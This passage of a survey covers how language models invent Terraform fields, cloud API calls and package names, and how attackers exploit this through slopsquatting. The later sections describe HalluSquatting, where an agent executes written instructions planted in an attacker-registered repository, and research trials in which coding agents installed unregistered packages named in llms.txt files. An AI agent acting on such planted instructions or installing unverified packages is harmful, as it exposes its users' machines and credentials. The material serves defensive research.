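The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed the linter in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, when it could see the error messages and try again. On a single attempt with the same instructions, it passed in 69% of cases for CloudFormation, 76% for CDK and 17.5% for Terraform. Linters also flag bad habits that wouldn't stop a deployment, so the Terraform result doesn't show how often deployments would fail.

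In the study by Davidson and colleagues, all of the model's Terraform files passed Checkov, even without retries. In the study by Vargas and colleagues, no file from the three large models passed Checkov when the prompt didn't mention security. The results probably differ because Davidson and colleagues started with files that already passed Checkov, so the model only had to avoid introducing failures, whereas Vargas and colleagues asked for new files.

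*SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of editing. Its 100 tasks use real CDK projects with an average of ten files. The model has to add a feature, such as a connection between two services, without breaking the rest. Automated tests then check whether the CloudFormation template that the project produces has the right resources, with the right permissions and settings. These tests are a kind of intent check, but they don't deploy anything to AWS.

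The best of 20 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 34% of the tasks on the first attempt. The paper appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do much better. Results also varied between attempts. In a repeated test, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28% of the tasks on its first try and 47% at least once in five tries.

Nearly all the answers from the leading models fitted into the existing project. The failures came later, when the project's code ran or the tests checked its template. Tarasova and colleagues class 40% to 85% of each model's errors as syntax errors, which are mainly properties used incorrectly in CDK code. Some of these properties don't exist, and others belong to a different version of CDK from the one the project uses.

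## Invented fields, resource types and API calls

Nekrasov and colleagues found that 61% of the errors in GPT-4o's Terraform files were arguments, blocks or resource types that Terraform did not recognise. Few of these names came from older versions of the AWS provider. Schema validation catches nearly all such mistakes in Terraform. Python scripts that call cloud APIs directly also contain invented names, but an ordinary type checker catches fewer of them.

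### 774 errors in GPT-4o's Terraform files

The 288 files that failed Terraform's own checks produced 774 errors. One researcher labelled each error and two others reviewed the labels.

| Error | Count |
|---|---|
| An argument that is not allowed | 326 |
| A required argument left out | 140 |
| An unsupported block (a named group of settings inside a resource) | 104 |
| A required block left out | 64 |
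| A resource type that does not exist | 44 |
| Other conflicts with the schema | 53 |
| Missing files, provider set-up and version problems | 31 |
| Syntax errors | 12 |

Conflicts with the schema made up 94.5% of GPT-4o's errors, and syntax errors only 1.5%. The model could write Terraform syntax well enough, but often got the names of AWS resource types and fields wrong.

Unrecognised names account for 474 of the errors, and omissions account for another 204. The model tended to leave out simple names, IDs that link one resource to another, such as `vpc_id`, and small settings such as `enabled`. The two groups probably partly overlap, because if a model misremembers the name of a required block, Terraform can report one error for the unknown block and another for the missing one. The 61% is a share of errors, not of files, and a few files with many errors weigh heavily in it.

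### Invented or out of date

A rejected name may never have existed, or it may come from an earlier version of the provider, in which case going back to that version would make the file work.

To find out whether outdated or invented names were more common, Nekrasov and colleagues searched the AWS provider's changelog, the list of changes that its developers publish with each release. They wrote rules to extract the resource type and the rejected name from each error message, and looked for both in the entries from June 2017 to April 2025. If a matching entry contained the word "deprecated", which developers use for features they discourage and plan to remove, they counted the name as outdated. Otherwise they counted it as invented.

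| Rejected name | Outdated | Counted as invented |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | 17 | 309 (94.8%) |
| Blocks | 2 | 102 (98.1%) |
| Resource types | 0 | 44 (100%) |

This is good evidence that outdated knowledge caused few of the errors. The provider's developers normally deprecate an argument before removing it in a later major release, so a removed argument should appear in the changelog. Outdated knowledge could also explain few of the omissions. The researchers found only two cases in which an omitted argument had become compulsory after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023.

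The evidence that GPT-4o made up all the other names is weaker, because the rules don't check whether a name is valid elsewhere in the current schema. In one of the paper's examples, Terraform rejected an argument called `set_identifier` in a DNS record, although the AWS provider defines that argument for DNS records. The model had probably put it inside a nested block, where it doesn't belong. The argument isn't deprecated, so the rules would count it as invented. They would also misclassify an argument borrowed from a related resource, or one whose removal the changelog records in other words, such as "removed" or "renamed".

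A stricter test would look up each rejected name in the full schema of every past version, at every level of the resource. Without that test, 94.8% is closer to an upper limit on the share of invented arguments than to an estimate. The result for resource types is more reliable, since a resource type can't end up in the wrong block, but it is based on only 44 errors.

Outdated names made up a much larger share of the errors in files that passed validation than in files that failed it. The researchers labelled 42 errors in files that passed validation but failed the intent check, and 10 of them (23.8%) involved outdated or deprecated resource types that Terraform still accepts. Validation catches names that don't exist but not deprecated ones, so deprecated names make up more of the remaining errors. Files that failed validation still contained more outdated names in total, 19 compared with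 10.

### Self-defined properties

CloudFormation templates contain the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues call it a "self-defined property", and it was the second most common error in their tests, at 6.44% of the total. Some of these properties did not exist and others belonged to a different AWS service, but all failed the schema check.

The 6.44% is hard to compare with the 42% of Terraform errors that were disallowed arguments. Zhang and colleagues counted errors over many rounds of correction, included errors from live deployments, and grouped errors by the exact wording of the message. Their five most common messages together covered only about 30% of all errors.

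Claude 3.5 made this error 37 times, against an average of 101 for the other five models. Part of the gap may come from the counting method, since Claude 3.5 usually needed fewer rounds to produce a working template and so had fewer chances to repeat a mistake.

Jouini used the same label for Terraform files. When the small model Qwen2.5-Coder 7B worked from examples in its prompt, self-defined properties caused 50% of its failures. The share fell to 23% when the model could look up documentation and had better instructions, and it was 9% for GPT-4o. Jouini concludes that the problem depends on model size, but size can't explain the drop from 50% to 23%, because both figures are for the same model.

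For newer models, the share of files that fail validation is an upper limit on the share that contain an invented name validation would reject. Without documentation, GPT-5.4 failed validation on 28 of Jouini's 186 tasks, so its limit was 15%. For GPT-4o, the limit was 41%. In tests by Vargas and colleagues, the limit for GPT-5.4 was also 15% (75 of 510 files). The true rates must be lower, because files fail validation for other reasons too.

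### Rarely used cloud calls

Besides declarative code, teams write Python scripts that call the cloud's API directly, for instance to delete old files or add a user to a group. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024), Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of whom worked at Amazon, tested whether models can reproduce these calls from memory. Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, has 622 short Python tasks for AWS and Azure. Each task sets up a connection to a cloud service, describes the next step in a comment, and stops before the call the model has to write.

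The researchers scored the answers without contacting the cloud. For each API call, they built a dummy function with the same required and optional arguments and checked whether the model's call matched those arguments. A call could therefore count as valid even if it named a server that didn't exist.

The table gives the share of valid answers by how often each call appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of source code that developers use to train models.

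| Model | More than 100 appearances | 11 to 100 | 10 or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |
| CodeGemma 7B | 87.8% | 52.7% | 12.4% |

The four models scored within six percentage points of each other on common API calls. GPT-4o was right three times as often as CodeGemma on rare calls, but it still failed on most tasks.

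The percentages imply that GPT-4o failed 164 of 267 tasks involving rare API calls. In 87 of the failures (53%), it used a call that doesn't exist. In 55 (34%), it chose the right call but gave it the wrong arguments, and in 22 (13%), it used a real call that does something else.

CodeGemma made three kinds of mistake in the examples that Jain and colleagues print. Given a comment about getting the "latest upgrade details" of an Azure deployment, it wrote `get_latest_upgrade_details`, which doesn't exist, instead of `get_compose_deployment_upgrade_progress`. In an AWS task, it used the right call but named an argument `LifecycleHookToken` instead of `LifecycleActionToken`. In another Azure task, it used `get_application_health`, which exists, but the correct call for the task was `get_deployed_application_health`.

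These are 2024 models, and newer ones probably get more of the rare calls right. The counts of how often each call appears are also rough, because the researchers matched calls by name. But cloud providers keep adding services, and every new call is rare at first.

### Old calls in old code

A model can also write a call that used to work. The machine learning library PyTorch once had a function called `torch.gels`. Its developers replaced it with `torch.lstsq` in 2019 and replaced that with `torch.linalg.lstsq` in 2021, and public code contains all three.

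Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 such pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries. They found 28,125 functions in public code that used one call or the other, cut each function off just before that line, and asked seven models to write the missing line. The models included GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B, both now long out of date.

Most answers used neither call. Of those that used either, 25% to 37% used the old one, depending on the model. The surrounding code made a large difference. The models chose the old call 70% to 90% of the time when the original function used it, and 9% to 18% of the time when the function used the new one. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of prompts, about a third of which came from outdated functions.

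None of the eight libraries is for cloud infrastructure, but the same thing probably happens there. A model that adds a resource to an old Terraform project will tend to follow the project's existing style, which is right if the project still uses an old version of the provider but causes problems if someone has upgraded the provider without updating the code.

The opposite mismatch occurs when the project is newer than the model's training data. Most of Tarasova and colleagues' tasks use version 2.178.2 or later of AWS's CDK. The researchers suggest that models misused properties either because they lacked information about a component or because their training ended before the release came out, but don't separate the two causes.

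It is hard to tell invented features from removed ones by error messages alone. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* that six models used non-existent features of Python libraries in 8.1% to 40% of their answers. They counted an answer if it failed with one of four kinds of Python error, such as a missing module or attribute. One of their examples of an imaginary feature is `use_line_collection`, an argument to a function in the plotting library Matplotlib that was real until the library's developers removed it. In two of the three benchmarks, more than 30% of the apparent inventions they inspected by hand came from vague task descriptions rather than the model, so the true rates of invention are lower than those reported.

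### Why models invent names

The clearest measured explanation comes from CloudAPIBench, in which Jain and colleagues found that models invent API calls most often when the name appeared only a few times in their training data. A call was also more likely to be wrong when the model gave a low probability to any piece of its name. Invented names are therefore often low-confidence guesses, but the finished code doesn't show how confident the model was.

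Models sometimes guess a call's name by copying the request. CodeGemma's `get_latest_upgrade_details`, for example, is the start of the comment with underscores between the words. This often works because many real calls are named this way, but it fails when the cloud provider has chosen a less obvious name.

Nekrasov and colleagues suspect that the training data makes this worse. Models mostly learn Terraform from public projects, not from the provider's schemas, and those projects are full of names that their authors made up. A typical example would be:

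```hcl
module "web" {
  source         = "./modules/server"
  enable_backups = true
}
```

Here `enable_backups` is valid because whoever wrote the module defined it. A model that has seen many such files might use the same name in an `aws_instance` resource, where it is not defined. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the errors and did not test it. OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's training data.

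Invention appears to be uncommon when recent agents can read the source they are describing. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents, including ones based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on updating the documentation of software projects whose files they could search. Of the 1,267 updates, 6.1% contained fabricated content, but in 33.1% an agent missed decisive evidence and filled the gap with a plausible assumption. Writing documentation is a different task from writing infrastructure code, and the study doesn't show how much file access helped because no agent worked without it.

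### What a closed schema catches

A closed schema lists every permitted name and rejects all others. If it also matches the provider version in use, it catches invented arguments, blocks and resource types. It also catches real names used in the wrong place, such as `set_identifier`, and most omissions.

Engineers can get nearly the same protection for cloud calls in Python by installing type stubs for the cloud provider's library. Of GPT-4o's 164 failures on rare calls, 142 (87%) involved a call that doesn't exist or arguments that don't fit. A type checker with complete and current stubs should reject all 142. It would accept the other 22, in which the call existed but did the wrong thing.

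Ordinary Python libraries are harder to check. Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran two type checkers, Mypy and Pyright, with automatically generated stubs, and inspected 600 cases by hand, 200 from each benchmark. The checkers flagged 19% to 57% of the cases, depending on the benchmark, but only 4% to 38% for the right reason. The researchers estimate that even an ideal static checker would find 48.5% to 77%. The type of a value often depends on the data. For example, averaging over a table returns one type of object for a single column and another for two. Some stubs also leave out what a function requires, such as a one-dimensional list.

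Checking code against a schema, even a complete one, doesn't show whether a real resource type is the right one. In one task, the user asked for a serverless cluster on MSK, AWS's message-streaming service. GPT-4o wrote `aws_msk_cluster`, a real type, instead of `aws_msk_serverless_cluster`. The mistake is understandable, because the request also asked for three broker nodes, and users can't choose the number of nodes in a serverless cluster. Wrong resource types accounted for 14 of the 42 intent errors.

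Real fields can also have wrong values, such as an image ID from another region, and some values are themselves names. The following block sets an option in Elastic Beanstalk, an AWS service that runs web applications:

```hcl
setting {
  namespace = "aws:autoscaling:asg"
  name      = "MaximumServers"
  value     = "4"
}
```

Terraform accepts the invented option name `MaximumServers` because it appears as the value of `name`, which the schema requires only to be a string. AWS rejects it during deployment because the real option is called `MaxSize`.

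Static checks also miss invented names in fields that accept any name, such as tags. The same kind of block can set environment variables, the named values that an application reads when it starts. An invented variable deploys without an error but has no effect.

A correct call can also fail because of the state of the account. A Python script that calls `delete_bucket` with a valid bucket name will pass any type checker, but AWS will reject the call if the bucket still has files in it.

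## Package names that do not exist

Unlike with a closed schema, anyone can add new names to a package registry, so a name that a model made up may later belong to a real package. In tests from April 2026, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names in five models' code did not match a real package.

### How an invented package reaches a server

A typical Dockerfile for a Python program looks like this:

```dockerfile
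FROM python:3.12-slim
COPY requirements.txt .
RUN pip install -r requirements.txt
```

The first line names a base image, a ready-made container image that the new one builds on. The second copies in a list of Python packages, and the third installs them. If the list contains a package that doesn't exist, `pip` stops with an error and there is no image to deploy.

A model can also invent the base image. *Refactoring for Dockerfile Quality* (2025) sorted 74 failed builds of model-written Dockerfiles by cause. Four failed because the base image was missing, mostly because the model had named one that doesn't exist. Another 20 failed because of dependency errors, a category that covers more than invented packages. Missing base images caused a larger share of failures when developers edited Dockerfiles themselves (16 of 108).

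Install commands also appear in the start-up scripts of new servers and in pipelines, which automatically test, build and deploy a project whenever someone changes it.

| Where the name is | When the tool fetches it | If the name doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile or requirements file | When the image is built | The build stops |
| Pipeline file | On every run that reaches the step | The job fails |
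| Start-up script | When each new server first boots | The deployment succeeds, but the software is missing |

A failed build is the least harmful of these outcomes, because it happens before deployment and someone sees it. Start-up scripts carry an extra risk because they contact the registry again for every new server, whereas an image keeps the packages it was built with. If a group of servers grows and shrinks with demand, the same script may run for months. In that time, someone could register a name that had been producing an unnoticed "not found" error, and new servers could then install that stranger's package.

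### Why cheap checks misjudge package names

Checks on the outer file treat an install command as plain text. For the Python code, an editor or type checker normally looks for an imported package among those installed on the same machine. It gives the same warning for an invented package as for a real one that the engineer hasn't installed yet, so engineers learn to ignore it. If the engineer then installs whatever the registry holds under the invented name, the warning disappears.

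Checking the registry is better, but it can only show that someone has published a package under that name, not that it is the package the model described. *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) therefore rejects comparison with a list of existing packages as a defence, since an attacker can add a name to that list by publishing a package under it. Once anyone has registered the name, every existence check passes and the installation succeeds. An unchanged file can fail a check one day and pass it the next, even though it has become more dangerous.

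### Import names and package names

Python packages often have one name for installation and another for import. To use OpenCV, an image-processing library, an engineer runs `pip install opencv-python` and then writes `import cv2`. The package `Pillow` provides the import `PIL`, and `scikit-learn` provides `sklearn`. Developers choose import names freely, and two packages may use the same one. As Spracklen and colleagues explain, no program can therefore work out for certain from code alone which packages that code needs.

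A checker that looks up `cv2` on PyPI may therefore report a correct import as made up. The opposite mistake happens when a tool copies import names into an install list. *LLM Agents for Generating Microservice-based Applications* (2025) describes a system that did this. Its developers first asked the model to list the packages to install, but the lists contained errors, so they scanned the generated code for imports and wrote the requirements file for a Docker container from those. The login service always imported `jwt`, which comes from the `PyJWT` package. The developers had to add a table to replace import names with package names, although the model had given the right package in a comment.

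Mistaking an import name for a package name is harder to notice when PyPI has a different package with that name. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026) checked code from two Llama models and flagged 179 package names as suspect. Ninety were already on PyPI, and the paper describes these as squats or poor imitations of well-known projects. But 54 of the 90 were `pil`, `faiss`, `tabula`, `haystack`, `camelot` or `skimage`, which are all import names of well-known packages. Raj and Sahu collected names from import statements as well as install commands, so much of this code may have been correct. In an install command, these six names would have fetched the wrong package.

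### The baseline from 2024

Spracklen and colleagues collected 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples from 16 models. About half the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. Only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed and which would help with the original task. They compared the names with the full lists of PyPI and npm packages from January 2024.

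The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. There were 205,474 distinct names among the nonexistent packages. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. The smallest DeepSeek model had the lowest among the open models, at 13.63%.

For infrastructure, the names in install commands matter most, because a machine may run the commands unattended. The three OpenAI models put 6,313 package names into `pip install` commands and invented 258 of them (4.1%), which is close to their overall rate of invented names.

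To test whether the invented names were random, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced one and ran each prompt ten more times. The same invented name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Rerunning a prompt therefore removes some invented names, but many others recur, and an attacker could predict those.

Few of the invented names closely resembled real ones. Of 76,489 distinct invented Python names, 13.4% were within two characters of a real package, and 48.6% differed from the nearest one by six characters or more. Another 8.7% were real JavaScript packages that the model had offered for Python. Only 0.17% were packages that had been removed from PyPI, so outdated knowledge explains even less here than it did for GPT-4o's Terraform arguments. The models mostly made up different names, and 81% of the distinct names appeared in only one model's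 output.

Spracklen and colleagues presented the study at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025, by which time all 16 models were old.

### Five models from 2026

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) ran the same prompts on five newer models and collected 199,840 answers. The table's first three columns give invented names as a share of all package mentions. The last column gives the share of answers with at least one invented name.

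| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both languages | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate per mention but the lowest per answer, mainly because it declined or returned no usable code for 31.5% of the prompts.

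DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, is no longer far behind the commercial ones. The best rate has hardly changed since GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59%, but the two studies collected names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements in the code, while Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to name packages, which can produce many more invented names. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) found that GPT-4o-mini invented 8.36% of its Python packages when it answered a programming question, and 37.09% when the prompt told it to provide a package. The newer models might have done worse than the table suggests if they had been tested with Spracklen and colleagues' method.

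The rate also varied with the type of prompt. Across the five models, it was 2.3% for older topics and 3.1% for more recent ones when the prompts were Stack Overflow questions, and 4.8% and 5.4% respectively when they were based on package descriptions.

One of Churilov's examples shows how ordinary an invented name can look. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to set up monitoring for a program and imported two packages, `@opentelemetry/auto` and `@opentelemetry/auto-instrumentations-node`. Only the second exists. (The prefix belongs to the OpenTelemetry project, so no outsider can publish the first.)

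#### Checking names against the live registries

The figures above come from the fourth version of Churilov's paper, dated November 2026. Earlier versions compared names with saved package lists from 2025. For the new version, Churilov looked up each name in the live registries by two separate methods and repeated the lookups at least 12 hours later. A name counted as absent only if all four lookups found nothing. If a package did exist, Churilov counted its name as invented only if the package was created after the model's answer, which meant someone had since registered the name.

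Churilov also removed names that could never have been packages, and imports that were correct but whose package has a different name. Together, the changes cut the number of mentions of invented packages by a fifth, from 7,955 to 6,363.

| Reason for removal | Mentions removed |
|---|---|
| Correct import of a package with another name | 906 |
| Name that the registry's rules forbid | 305 |
| Package that existed before the model's answer | 299 |
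| Uncertain status or other reasons | 82 |

More than half of the correction therefore came from the `cv2` problem rather than the live lookups. Churilov still counted an import name as a possible invention if any model had also used it in an install command, because the command would fetch whatever package has exactly that name.

Much press coverage still repeats the old rates of 4.62% to 6.10% and the old counts of 127 names that all five models invented and 53 names that an outsider could register. The new version replaces the rates and the count of 127 but gives no new estimate of how many names an outsider could register.

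#### Names that all five models invent

By the corrected count, all five models invented the same 104 package names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. These make up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of the mentions, so switching to another provider's model would not reliably get rid of the most common invented names.

Of the 104 names, 54 are one character away from a registered package. Churilov suggests that the models may have learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or may have extended a naming pattern too far. Four of the 16 npm names are modules that the web framework Ember supplies inside its main package. Installing them by name fails, but importing them in an Ember project can be correct. These four names account for 148 of the 209 npm mentions in the shared set.

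#### Python and JavaScript

All five models invented package names more often in Python than in JavaScript, whereas the 2024 models on average did so more often in JavaScript (21.3%, against 15.8% in Python). Churilov's tentative explanation is that Python's more varied naming conventions give a model more ways to combine words into a plausible name.

Import names may still account for part of the gap. The mapping that Churilov used to recognise them covers about 1,157 names, so a correct import of a rarer package can be counted as invented. This is less of a problem in JavaScript, because import statements normally use the package name.

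#### What the 2026 rates leave out

Spracklen and colleagues published their prompts in January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them, which would make the rates too low. Churilov did not test fresh prompts for comparison. The identity of one model is also uncertain, because DeepSeek's interface sometimes returned the name of a later version.

A bigger gap for infrastructure code is that the study covered only the first package in each `pip install` command and left out requirements files, where Dockerfiles usually get their package lists. The prompts were general programming tasks. None of the five models could search the web or query a registry, and none was among the strongest models of late 2026. An agent that looks up each package before using it could have a much lower rate of nonexistent names.

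### Small local models and coding agents

Small models that run on a company's own machines still invent far more names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters by asking them to recommend packages for 4,000 tasks in Python, JavaScript, Ruby and Rust. Between 16.1% (Mistral 7B) and 47.9% (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) of the recommended packages did not exist. For Python alone, the range was 12.1% to 35.6%. Size made a large difference within a family. For example, the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 invented 38.2% of the names it recommended, while the 4-billion-parameter version invented 18.4%.

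Asking directly for package names probably raises these rates. Djire and colleagues excluded modules such as `os` and `math`, which come with Python and are not on PyPI. A simple lookup counts these as invented, a common error that would have raised the average Python rate from 24.7% to 32.3%. Churilov checked for the same error and found no built-in modules among the candidates from the earlier versions.

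In the test closest to infrastructure work, Raj and Sahu gave only 20 security and DevOps prompts to Llama 3.1 8B. In one of the 20 cases, the model's answer still had a flagged package after a retry. On prompts that tried to trick it into naming a fake package, its failure rate was between 40% and 73%. A weak model can thus be fairly reliable on routine tasks that use well-known packages but unreliable when someone asks for an obscure or imaginary one.

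No published study appears to measure how often coding agents with web search invent packages. *StateMirror* (2026) measures a related error, invented tool calls. It examined 4,398 recorded runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and run code, and confirmed 9,595 invented tool calls among about 120,800 actions, or roughly 8%. A tool call is an instruction to do something, such as run a command, so this rate is weak evidence of how often agents invent packages. The study does show that an agent can keep inventing things even when it gets error messages back. The rate in ordinary use may be lower, because most of the sampled runs (3,560) had failed.

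*Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) tested agents on building Docker environments for existing software projects. Failed image builds were the most common problem. Stronger models wrote better test scripts but did little better at building images. The benchmark doesn't separate build failures caused by invented packages from those with other causes, such as incompatible versions of real packages.

### Invented references other than packages

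Pipelines load code by name in another way. GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, lets a workflow file use ready-made steps, called actions, that other people have published:

```yaml
steps:
  - uses: actions/checkout@v4
```

In `actions/checkout@v4`, `actions` is a GitHub account, `checkout` is a repository (a project's store of files) and `v4` is a version. GitHub downloads the action when the workflow runs, and the run fails if any of the three doesn't exist. A YAML checker accepts any text in this position.

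Li and Gao asked four models to write workflow files for 20,010 pipeline tasks. They could not find 70% of the actions that GPT-4o-mini named, or 96% of those named by a Llama model tuned by the search company Perplexity. Between 2% and 9% of versions were also invented. Li and Gao don't say whether they counted each distinct action only once. If they did, a real action used in thousands of files would count the same as an invented one used in a single file, and far fewer than 70% of the workflows might fail.

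Ghaleb and Rathnayake's *Can LLMs Write CI?* (2025) gives some reason to suspect this. They inspected 90 workflow files from GPT-4o by hand and found mostly valid YAML in which the model had misinterpreted the request or left out steps. A typical unrequested addition was `actions/checkout@v4`, which is a real action. But they compared the files with reference answers and did not test whether each action existed, so the study can't settle the question. All the models in both studies are at least a generation old.

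Web pages can load a JavaScript package from a content-delivery network, a service that keeps copies of files on servers around the world, without an install command. The link contains the name of an npm package, which the network fetches from npm when someone requests it. Li and Gao found between 24 and 200 invented packages per model in such links. That is few for about 210,000 prompts, but a tool that scans only install commands and import statements would miss all of these packages. The page deploys normally, and the missing file causes an error only in a visitor's browser.

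Models also invent web addresses. In Li and Gao's tests, 1.7% to 3.4% of the domains and 6% to 18% of the GitHub accounts in the generated code were invented or had expired. A more common problem was a real domain with a missing file, which affected 13% to 23% of the outside resources. Start-up scripts often download installers from addresses like these. By default, the usual download command, `curl`, doesn't treat a "not found" page as an error, so the server running the script may save that page and try to run it as the installer.

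## Attacks through invented package names, and the defences

Slopsquatting means registering a package under a name that models tend to invent. Anyone who follows the model's suggestion then installs the attacker's package instead of getting a "not found" error.

Seth Larson, who works on security at the Python Software Foundation, coined the term "slopsquatting", according to The Register's *LLMs can’t stop making up software dependencies and sabotaging everything* (2025). "Slop" is a rude word for AI output.

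Two older attacks also exploit package names. Typosquatters register names a letter or two away from a popular package's and wait for someone to mistype. In dependency confusion, an attacker publishes a package on a public registry under the same name as one that a company keeps on its own servers, and the company's tools may fetch the public one instead.

Typosquatting relies on a user getting a package name wrong, and dependency confusion relies on a tool fetching a package from the wrong registry. Slopsquatting can succeed even when an engineer copies the command exactly and `pip` fetches the package it names. Checking the spelling doesn't help, because the name was invented and there is no correct spelling to compare it with.

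Package tools can run a package's code while installing it, so a malicious package can do damage before any program uses it. With infrastructure code, the installation may happen in a pipeline, which often holds credentials that can change a company's cloud account, or in a start-up script, which runs as root on AWS.

Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who registered harmless packages to see who would install them. There is much less evidence of real attacks.

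### Harmless packages that researchers registered

In 2023, the security researcher Bar Lanyado found that ChatGPT recommended a nonexistent JavaScript package named after a real database. Lanyado showed that someone could create a package with that name and install it by following ChatGPT's instructions.

In a later, larger test, according to Willison in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado put 2,500 programming questions to several models and recorded which invented package names came up repeatedly. One was `huggingface-cli`. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, has a command-line tool, but it comes with a package of a different name. Lanyado published a harmless package as `huggingface-cli` in January 2024, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months.

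The package was empty, according to ITPro's *Hackers take advantage of AI hallucinations to sneak malicious software packages*. Lanyado also published a control package, because security scanners download new packages automatically and would otherwise have inflated the download count.

Even so, 30,000 downloads don't mean that models misled 30,000 people. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes* points out that the downloads could have come from generated code, bad advice on message boards or users' own mistakes. Several projects on GitHub used or recommended the package, including one of Hugging Face's own, which the company corrected after Lanyado reported it. A single invented name can account for many downloads once it is in a project's instructions, because everyone who follows them downloads the package, and so does every automated test that runs them.

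In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security also harmlessly registered a package name on npm, `react-codeshift`. It looks like a blend of the names of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. Forkast describes the package as one a model had invented.

Registries can't easily measure the problem themselves, because a request for a package includes its name but not the reason for choosing it. Larson told The Register that without more transparency, it would be difficult, and probably impossible, to count the install attempts that models cause.

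### HalluSquatting

In July 2026, researchers from Tel Aviv University, the Technion and the software company Intuit extended the idea from packages to code repositories and skills, which are add-ons that give an AI assistant new instructions and tools. They call the attack HalluSquatting.

People who ask an agent to fetch a project from GitHub often give only the project's name, so the model has to supply the account that owns it. If it guesses an account that doesn't exist, an attacker can register that name. Invented actions in GitHub workflow files create the same risk.

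According to SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*, the attacker can put written instructions in the repository instead of hidden malicious code, and the agent reads them and carries them out through its own terminal.

In the study's worst cases, models supplied wrong names in 85% of requests to copy a repository and 100% of requests to install a skill. The researchers concentrated on popular new projects, which appeared little in the models' training data. In one test, an assistant tried to install 14 skills ten times each, and 127 of the 140 attempts (91%) led to a name that nobody had registered. But the researchers had picked skills whose names they expected models to get wrong, so this rate isn't an estimate for the whole marketplace.

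The researchers also tested six coding assistants on one project. The assistants fetched the researchers' copy instead of the original in 20% to 65% of trials, which showed that the attack works against real products. The attack had no victims because the publicly available copies were harmless and the researchers ran the hostile versions only on their own machines.

The researchers notified the companies before publishing and withheld some details. Most did not accept responsibility. GitHub replied that it saw no security risk in its own service, since anyone may create a repository under an unclaimed name, and attributed the problem to models and agents. Cursor, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the report fell outside their bug bounty programmes. Anthropic referred the researchers to a separate address for problems with model behaviour and had not replied there by the time they wrote up the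 work.

Google passed the report to a product team, and the developers of the coding assistant Cline said they would consider adding warnings. ClawHub, the marketplace for the skills, agreed that invented names were a supply-chain risk and was considering reserving the riskiest ones. It also said its automated security reviews would block a malicious skill. The experiment didn't test that defence because the researchers published only harmless skills there.

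### Unclaimed names in files written for agents

An agent can also get a wrong package name from a document. Many websites now have an `llms.txt` file, which describes the site and lists its important pages for AI models. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files and found that a plugin had generated two thirds of them.

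In August 2026, news outlets reported that researchers at an Israeli startup had looked for such files on 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that they found 8,265 files, of which 120 pointed to at least one unregistered package or domain name. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so about 2% of the domains had such a file.

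The researchers registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server. Within an hour, a machine at a Fortune 500 company had installed one, and a few dozen more installations followed. The packages also reported which program had started the installation, and these included the agents Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes from Nous Research, according to TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code*.

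This is better evidence that agents install unknown packages on company machines than the `huggingface-cli` downloads are, because the researchers could trace each installation to an agent. It is weaker evidence about invented package names, because TechRadar describes the faulty documentation as a mixture of hallucinated, outdated and otherwise incorrect material. A package that its owner has deleted gives attackers the same opening as one that never existed.

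A company can correct its own files, but its agents also read other companies' documentation. TechRadar's second remedy is therefore to stop agents from treating documentation as instructions to execute.

### Evidence of real attacks

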